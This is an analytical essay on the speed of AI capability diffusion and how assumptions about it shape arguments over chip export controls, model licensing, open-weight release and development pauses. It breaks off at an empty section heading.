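# How fast AI capabilities spread: the hidden assumption in arguments over export controls, licensing, open weights and pauses

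## What "diffusion speed" means and why AI policy depends on it

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build, obtain or run an AI model of a given capability from the developer that first reaches it to others. Its speed matters to governments because most proposals for controlling advanced AI try to keep some group from having a capability for some time. How long a given group can be kept from having it is a factual question, but people on different sides of the policy debate often assume different answers without saying so.

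One common measure compares the frontier (the most capable models in existence) with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Writers cite lags of a few months in arguments for opposite policies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, notes that most of the strong ones are Chinese, and concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek set off a similar dispute early in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said its new model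 came close to "U.S. models 7-10 months older" (quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*). Some took DeepSeek's success as a sign that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that it made those limits more important. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping the chip limits, arguing that they do not achieve their aims. These writers could agree on the size of the lag and still disagree about how a policy change would affect it.

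Four policies run through the debate.

- Chip export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to a rival country. The United States introduced its first controls of this kind in October 2022, and a rule issued in late 2026 also covers Chinese developers who rent American chips in data centres abroad.
- Licensing requires a developer to get a government's permission before it releases a model, or limits who may use the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to a similar end against two Anthropic models, and according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic* both went offline worldwide for 18 days.
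- Open-weight release is a developer's decision to publish a model's parameters, which it cannot afterwards recall. Governments can encourage, tolerate or restrict it.
- Pauses stop frontier development for a time, in one country or by agreement between several. Milder proposals only slow it: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for "pacing", which leaves developers free to keep training models but gives them time to make each one safe.

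### Gap, lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leader and a follower in AI, distinguishes three measures of how far behind the follower is. A follower is any developer or country behind the frontier and trying to reach it. The capability gap is the distance between the two on some scale at one moment. On Epoch AI's index, that distance averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which is what "four months behind" refers to. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. Test scores give the first two, but a chart of past releases can't show catch-up time because the leaders kept advancing throughout.

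A small example shows how far lag and catch-up time can differ. Suppose a leader and two followers each gain 1 point a month, and both followers trail the leader by 6 points. Each follower then has a calendar lag of six months.

Follower A makes all of its progress through its own research. If the leader stops, A keeps gaining 1 point a month and catches up in six months.

Follower B gains only 0.2 points a month through its own research. It gets the other 0.8 from the leader, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or training on its models' outputs (distillation). Suppose, as Gan does, that the gain from the leader shrinks in proportion to the gap, because there is less left to learn. When B has closed half the gap, it gains 0.6 points a month, and just before it catches up, it gains little more than 0.2. B takes about 12 months to close the whole gap.

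In Gan's full model, compute (the chips and computing time that developers use to train, test and run models) grows, and better models speed up research. Two followers that both start six months behind the leader still take different times to catch up. One that owes 81% of its initial progress to the leader takes 12.0 months, while one with the same compute as the leader takes 4.4. The second takes less time than its lag partly because it covers the leader's old ground with more compute than the leader had at the time. The 12 months is an input that Gan took from a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the difference between the two followers deserves more weight than either figure. That difference is enough to show that a short calendar lag does not by itself rule out a pause.

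Adoption is the spread of actual use through firms, governments and households, and it can be slow even when capabilities diffuse quickly. A hospital can download a strong open-weight model in an afternoon and then spend years fitting it to its records, staff and legal duties. A country could also trail in model capabilities but lead in using AI in its factories. Brookings puts China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier, but it also describes national programmes such as "AI Plus" for bringing AI into manufacturing, health care and government services.

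Which of the two matters depends on the concern. One capable group with one capable model may be enough for a serious cyberattack, so average use across the economy is a poor measure of that risk. Average use matters more for national power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why talk of an AI race treats model capabilities as decisive and gives less attention to manufacturing, energy and deployment. That criticism is fair when people infer economic or military strength from a benchmark lead.

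### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Any given capability reaches more and more actors over time, yet the same few developers keep reaching new capabilities first. These two facts seem to conflict, which causes much of the confusion about diffusion. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains both with one mechanism, adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which had worked it out for training data.

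The mechanism is a chain of two conversions. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. In symbols,

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the sum a developer spends on training compute, f_h(i) is the number of operations it buys, and f_a converts those operations into performance p. Both conversions improve with time. Pilz and colleagues report that the chips used for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

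The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, can train a better model on the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor who spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then, the other two can train models well beyond X. The large investor still reaches new capabilities first because the efficiency gains that let the individual train a model with X also let the large investor train a more capable one.

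Their curves have no dates, but we can roughly estimate the waiting times. Together, the two rates above cut the cost of reaching X about thirteenfold in two years. If we round that down to tenfold, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach X two years after the leader, and an actor with a hundredth of it would get there four years after.

Some followers have moved much faster than that. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimates, it scored within 2 points of GPT-5 and took about a tenth of the compute to train. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and one pair of models is weak evidence. Still, a compute difference this large suggests either that efficiency now improves much faster than those older rates or that followers get a good deal of help from the leaders' work.

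The basic model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, which widens the gap. But published weights, paid access over the internet and theft can narrow it by letting actors skip the cost of training. Useful performance can also have a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else could catch up.

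The two effects matter for different policies. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China cares about relative position, which the performance effect can preserve for years while older capabilities spread. Someone who fears that a small group will use AI to design a weapon is worried about one fixed capability, and the leaders' having something better helps only if they can use it for defence. In that case the adaptation buffer matters most, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, in which society can prepare.

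### Five questions about any claim of speed

A statement such as "China is months behind" is too vague to test. Five details make it testable.

1. Which actor? A Chinese laboratory that trains its own models, a firm that downloads them and a lone individual face different obstacles. A shortage of advanced chips may hold up the laboratory and hardly affect someone who needs only enough hardware to run a finished model.

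2. Which capability? Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of four months on the general index, 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture. A single average can hide the capability that a policy is meant to contain.

3. From what starting date? The clock can start when a developer first has a capability internally, when it releases the model or when somebody notices what the model can do. These can be far apart, since developers do not always find a dangerous capability at once. The year of the estimate matters as well. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in 2022, that it later shrank to months, and that in July 2026 it seemed to be down to weeks.

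4. By what route? A follower can repeat the leader's research, distil its models, hire its people, download published weights or steal unpublished ones. Each policy blocks only some of these. A ban on chip sales does nothing to stop a download.

5. Under what policy? Every lag measured since October 2022 is a lag under American chip controls, some of them leaky. It does not tell anyone what the lag would have been without them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a scenario analysis of December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in total compute over China in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Whether an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in models is a further question, but a forecast that leaves the policy out is hard to interpret.

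### Cruxes and unstated premises

A crux is a factual question whose answer would change someone's position on a policy. Two people with the same goals may support opposite policies because they disagree on a crux. In AI policy, the speed of diffusion is often an unstated crux. Readers can usually work out what speed an argument assumes by asking what speed would make its conclusion fail.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, and suggested using export controls to build up a lead first. If that lead were two years, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on safety. If developers stopped advancing for those six months, they would lose the lead to any follower that could catch up in less time. The proposal therefore depends on a catch-up time comfortably longer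 than six months, and on export controls being able to secure it. The two-year lead is less essential than it seems, because even with a lag of only six months the plan could work against Gan's first follower, which needs 12 months to draw level, though it would fail against the second, which needs 4.4 months.

Hedlin's case for American open-weight models fails if Chinese developers need many years to match an American model. Publishing the model would then give the world a capability with no substitute, meaning that no other model or route would provide it. There would also be little danger of losing the open ecosystem to China. Hedlin's conclusion is much easier to accept if Chinese alternatives arrive within months whatever American companies do.

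The same question also identifies objections that do not depend on speed. R Street Institute makes two complaints about the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The first is that it helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models, which presupposes that those developers were already close behind. The second is that it made American AI less attractive to adopt by revealing a government "kill switch". This second complaint would stand even if the nearest rival were ten years behind, so measuring the lag will not change the mind of someone who cares mainly about the kill switch.

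Policy arguments may also depend on how fast capabilities will spread in the future. Rhodium Group traces the dispute over chip controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls expect that its full form, in which models build their successors without human help, could be months away, and that the United States has only a limited window to use its lead in compute. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others on the opposing side see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of development, and argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Both sides could accept every lag measured in 2026 and still disagree, because their main dispute is whether the leader's advantage will grow once AI does the research.

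## Chip export controls: can the spread to China be slowed?

Chinese developers can read the same research papers as American developers, but they have depended on American designs for the most powerful AI chips. Supporters of export controls want to use that dependence to delay the spread of AI capabilities to China. Opponents doubt that controls can do this for long, or think the delay isn't worth the drawbacks. Both sides make assumptions about how fast China can build its own chips and how soon AI will be powerful enough for a lead to matter.

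### The record since 2022

The controls of October 2022 required exporters to get a licence to sell China chips above certain performance limits. One goal, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was to "strangle" the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. The first version left room for workarounds. *Where the Chips Fall*, also from CSIS, recounts that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. Nvidia designed a chip for China that met the limits, the H800. The US banned its sale to China in October 2023, but Amodei thinks that DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped by then.

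In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips, with controls on some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was not formally withdrawn until November 2026.

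Policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government halted sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and three months later it let them resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

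Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials decide case by case whether to license exports of certain advanced chips to China. Previously, they presumed that they would refuse. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) below 21,000, and it also limits memory bandwidth. An exporter must certify that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its American shipments of the same product and that American customers will face no delays. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch. The presumption of refusal remains for more powerful chips and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

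Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that this change shrank the performance gap between the chips the US withholds from China and the best ones China may buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also found that Nvidia's chips had doubled in speed on a common type of AI calculation every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap amounts to about six and a half years of chip progress and the new one to a little over two and a half. These are comparisons of single chips, and a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

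Few H200s have been exported to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, so reluctance at the top of the agency does not seem to be the reason. Part of the reason is that Beijing also reviews H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

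The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

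In December 2026, a Chinese company can apply for H200-class chips but has almost no legal way to buy better ones. It can rent restricted chips abroad in large numbers only from a provider with a licence.

### From "millions of chips" to a 12–24 month lead

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek is an early version of the argument for tight controls, based on how many chips advanced AI would need. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, creating a "bipolar" world. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have it for a time, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better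 AI. Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

DeepSeek's low training costs did not change his mind. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of any given capability about fourfold a year, so a cheap model that roughly matched older American ones fit the trend. He also expected the performance effect to keep the leaders' demand for chips high. He did not think smuggling could supply enough chips to make up for the controls. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but ten billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

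This argument fails if China obtains millions of advanced chips, from any source, before AI of that kind arrives. Smuggling already appears to be larger than Amodei expected. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The estimate is second-hand and the conversion is rough, but even the low end is close to the million chips that Amodei thought would be hard to smuggle. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators in December he believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into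 China.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a fuller version of the case. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The paper puts the American lead at "at least several months" and argues that, if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028. Such a lead, it says, would give democracies time to set the rules for the most powerful systems, ease the pressure on developers to skip safety work, and put Washington in a stronger position to talk to Beijing about safety.

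The paper's starting premise is that compute decides who leads. Anthropic grants that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, abundant data and cheap energy, but argues that these are irrelevant without enough chips. Better methods can't make up for a chip shortage, in its view, because finding them takes experiments, which require compute. As models do more of the research, an advantage in chips should lead to an advantage in methods too.

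The case for export controls also depends on China being unable to replace the chips Washington withholds. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chip patterns, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Chinese executives complain of a shortage of compute.

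If both premises are right, Chinese models should be far behind, but they are not. Anthropic blames loopholes. Chinese developers smuggle chips, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They also rent chips in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models. And they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

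### Testing the 12–24 months

How large a lead should an advantage in chips produce? Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose that Amodei's fourfold yearly improvement in methods reaches both countries at once. By the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues, the follower's lag is then the time those gains take to offset its smaller supply of compute:

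lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly improvement)

With a compute ratio of 11 and a fourfold yearly improvement, the lag is about 21 months. If both countries also triple their compute every year, the yearly improvement becomes twelvefold and the lag falls to about 12 months. Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable if compute determines the lag.

The same formula supports the premise less well when applied to the present. Rhodium Group put the American advantage in 2027 at sixfold without strict enforcement, which should produce a lag of 9 to 16 months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, actually trail by four months, which would fit a follower with about half the leader's compute. Smuggled and rented chips can't explain all of this difference, because the sixfold figure already assumes weak enforcement. The rest might be due to distillation or to Chinese developers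 concentrating their chips on a few models, or compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks.

This exposes a tension in Anthropic's argument. If Chinese developers keep up with few chips, compute is less decisive than the first premise requires. If they keep up because they have obtained many chips, the controls have not constrained them very much. Anthropic can keep both premises only if distillation explains much of how Chinese developers keep up, so its case depends on that claim more than the space given to it suggests.

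The deadline is a bigger obstacle than the size of the lead. Chinese models that trail by four months in December 2026 match the American models of August 2026. For the lead to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, Chinese developers could make no more than 16 months of American progress in those two years. They would have to slow to two-thirds of the American pace, which seems possible if the November rule works and distillation becomes much harder. For the lead to reach 24 months, they could make no more than four months of progress, which is close to a standstill for developers who already have a large stock of chips.

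### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote a book on how new technologies affect the rise of great powers, responded to the paper about two weeks later. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he questions seven of the paper's assumptions. The two most relevant here are about time.

Ding does not accept Anthropic's forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, which would make the next two years decisive. Amodei's essay had said 2026–2027, and Ding compares such forecasts to the basketball player who was "always two years away from being two years away". The date has slipped less than he suggests, since arrival by 2028 is compatible with 2026–2027. But he is right that the whole case for urgency depends on the forecast.

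Ding also disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly through economies and armed forces. Electrification took decades to change militaries, and it changed them more through communication, transport and logistics than through spectacular new weapons. He cites an OpenAI experiment as an early sign that AI will follow the same pattern. Three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around directing and checking AI agents. An army or a national economy would have to make such adjustments on a much larger scale.

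This argument is about adoption. It leaves open how quickly Chinese developers match American models, but it lowers the value of a lead. If two countries adopt AI at the same rate, a two-year lead in models remains a two-year lead in use. But if adoption takes thirty years, even a modest difference in how fast firms and ministries adopt AI will outweigh that lead. Ding thinks the difference favours the United States. Anthropic fears that China could win on adoption with slightly weaker models. Ding replies that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share, despite strong Chinese cloud companies.

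Adoption is fast in some places, though. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Ding concludes from the same case that many of their systems were already fairly well defended. Either way, one software team put a new model to serious use very quickly. Electrification is therefore a poor guide to dangers such as cyberattacks, where one capable group is enough to do harm.

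Ding's other objections vary in strength. He argues that Anthropic offers a false choice between American and authoritarian AI, because the two countries' technologies are thoroughly mixed. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He also doubts that a large American lead makes AI development safer, and warns that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation with China on safety. He concedes "some validity" to the assumption that China's government would have had first access to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. His answer on distillation is the weakest of the seven. He worries that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, and questions whether a company that settled a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion should be complaining, but he offers no evidence that Chinese developers could keep up without distillation.

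Ding's reply works only if AI's main effects on national power are roughly a decade or more away. It fails if AI gives a country a decisive advantage within the few years that controls might last.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's objection is about chips more than models. Huang called export control "a failure" in May 2025, when the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). By October he put it at zero. He said then that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology" (Fortune, 2025). He has since argued that the policy "has already largely backfired" because giving up so large a market speeds up China's push to supply itself with chips (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia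 now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, so he does not argue for giving China equal access. But he also said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. The Trump administration gave a similar reason for the H200 rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

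The argument is that banning Nvidia chip sales to China would help Huawei. Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving from Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, to a rival's takes a lot of work. Chinese developers have little reason to do that work as long as they can buy Nvidia chips. If a ban made them switch, Huawei would gain customers, revenue to invest and feedback on its products.

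Sales will have the intended effect only if the permitted chip is better than Huawei's, so that Chinese firms want it, but not so good or so plentiful that Chinese developers can close the gap in models. The January rule is meant to satisfy both conditions by capping performance and volume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales would still give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, making it better able to build frontier models. As Chinese chips improve, fewer US chips will meet both conditions, and none will once Chinese chips match the best that Washington is willing to sell.

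Chinese dependence on American chips also requires Beijing to accept them, and it no longer seems willing to. It has restricted imports of a chip that Chinese companies want, while domestic suppliers take over the market. Huang can fairly say that American bans pushed Beijing into this. Anthropic replies that China launched its big programmes for chip independence, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Either way, selling H200s in 2026 will not easily restore the earlier dependence.

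Chinese firms can hold most of a domestic market that is short of chips while making only a few per cent of what Nvidia makes, so Nvidia's loss of market share there does not prove that China has replaced Nvidia's chips.

There is more direct evidence that controls changed what Chinese developers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied public language-model code to modify it, before and after major American policy decisions. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them on less hardware. These are correlations, and Chinese AI was also growing quickly for other reasons in those years. If the controls contributed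 to these changes, they may have slowed the arrival of frontier capabilities in China while speeding up the spread of slightly older ones to everybody else, since anyone can download the resulting open models.

Nvidia's argument holds only if losing American supply greatly speeds up Chinese chipmaking, and if that industry becomes competitive before AI becomes decisive. It fails if Huawei's output is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's at that point, because later independence would help China little in this contest. It also fails if Beijing would have built up its chip industry just as fast with Nvidia in the market.

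### How long is long enough?

Opponents often add that controls rarely hold back a technology for long. For example, CSIS recounts that in September 2023, eleven months after the first chip controls, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit the rules had tried to enforce. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek's models and Huawei's rebuilding of the Chinese supply chain to show how hard it is to slow Chinese firms, let alone stop them.

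But "for long" has to be defined in years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. That was no lasting American monopoly, but it was at least twice the lead that Anthropic wants in AI. History counts against Anthropic only if controls usually fail within a year or two. The Huawei phone seems to be an example of such a failure, but it showed that a Chinese factory could make an advanced chip, not that it could make the great many needed to train frontier models.

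Some of The Cairo Review's objections do not depend on China catching up. They are that the controls cause large losses for chip companies, lead China to retaliate with bans on critical minerals, and make an international agreement on AI safety harder to reach. One danger would grow if the controls worked. Factories in Taiwan make the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were using those chips to approach human-level AI while China could not, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

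ChinAI repeats a point from one of Ding's earlier critiques, that if AI has a major impact only after a decade or more, the benefits of controls become "more muted" and their drawbacks more serious, because China will have had time to build an independent chip industry beyond the reach of future American controls. On this view, the case for controls depends on transformative AI coming soon. But tighter controls can do little about anything that happens within the next few months, because chips that China already has will stay useful for years and foreign data centres have until February 2027 to comply with the November rule.

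The view that export controls only make sense if transformative AI comes soon also assumes that China will close the chip gap in the meantime. Anthropic's figures for Huawei only run to 2027, so China could still close the gap after that. But if Huawei were still producing 2% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2036, the controls would restrict China as much then as they do now, and the late arrival of transformative AI would not have been a reason to drop them.

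## Licensing and restricted release: does holding back one country's models buy time?

Unlike chip controls, which try to slow a rival, licensing and restricted release hold back a country's own developers. Both keep a finished model from the public, or from some customers, until somebody judges it safe enough. A government can only license developers within its reach, so the time it gains depends on how soon a developer outside that reach offers the same capability.

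### The 2023 case for licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an influential early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried about models that might, for example, let a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any existing model was that dangerous, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways of enforcing them, such as licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI".

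Part of their reasoning was what they called the "proliferation problem". Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. They might get it because the developer published it, a competitor reproduced it or somebody stole it, possibly before release. Even when a developer offered a model only through a paid interface, others commonly matched or improved on its results "within 1-2 years".

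The examples range from almost no delay to two years. Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers took about three months to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though later research suggested that models made this way did not match the original. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after about seven months, but a licensing system would probably cover DeepMind too. Outsiders trained a full equivalent from scratch in only one case, an open version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, which took them about two years.

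The proposal assumed that capabilities would spread too quickly for a regulator to wait for evidence of harm, but slowly enough that a model withheld by its developer would stay out of other hands for a useful length of time. Anderljung and colleagues compared withholding a model to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. That practice works only if nobody else finds and exploits the flaw in the meantime.

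### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). A model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he argued, is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service. People with the full model then have far more power than people with the service, so anyone who wants power will try to get the full version. They can bribe someone, steal it or spend about $100 million training their own, which even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Howard called proliferation "impossible to control". He thought serious enforcement would end in surveillance of everyone's computers, because volunteers could pool gaming machines to train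 a model. He preferred to regulate risky uses and to protect sensitive places, such as chemical laboratories, directly.

The claim that nobody can control proliferation is in tension with the claim that a licence concentrates power, because a licence can keep power in a few hands only if it stops most people from getting the model. Howard's answer is that governments, large companies and criminals would get the full model, but law-abiding people without $100 million would not. This is consistent only as long as nobody publishes a comparable model. By Howard's own account, the best open models in July 2023 were still worse than GPT-4. Open-weight models are now about four months behind the frontier, so the public he worried about can download something nearly as good. A licence on closed models therefore does less for safety, and also concentrates less power than he feared.

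Howard's argument for waiting has held up less well. He wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043.

His follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), distinguishes "release" (publishing the model itself) from "deployment" (using it in a product or service). He expected rules on release not to affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they seldom publish their leading models. Two years later, the US government restricted deployment by two of those companies, which few people had expected. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI had publicly called for licensing in the earlier debate, but the federal government later became more worried about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

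### Mythos and its head start

Anthropic restricted a model before the government did. On 7 April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

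Anthropic at first gave no date for when others would catch up, saying only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Alex Stamos, a security executive, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in "something like six months". On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class "within 6 to 12 months", or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release such models without safeguards.

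One American competitor, OpenAI, needed less time. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a model that was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. But Sol did not produce a full working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers without help.

Open-weight models were further behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July. On the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.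 The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's range, and they also show that a licence can gain more time than voluntary restraint. If only one company holds back a model, the delay ends when any competitor releases an equivalent. For Mythos, OpenAI could have done that in less than three months. If a licence covers every American developer, the delay lasts until someone abroad catches up or steals the model, which in this case took longer.

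### The June withdrawals

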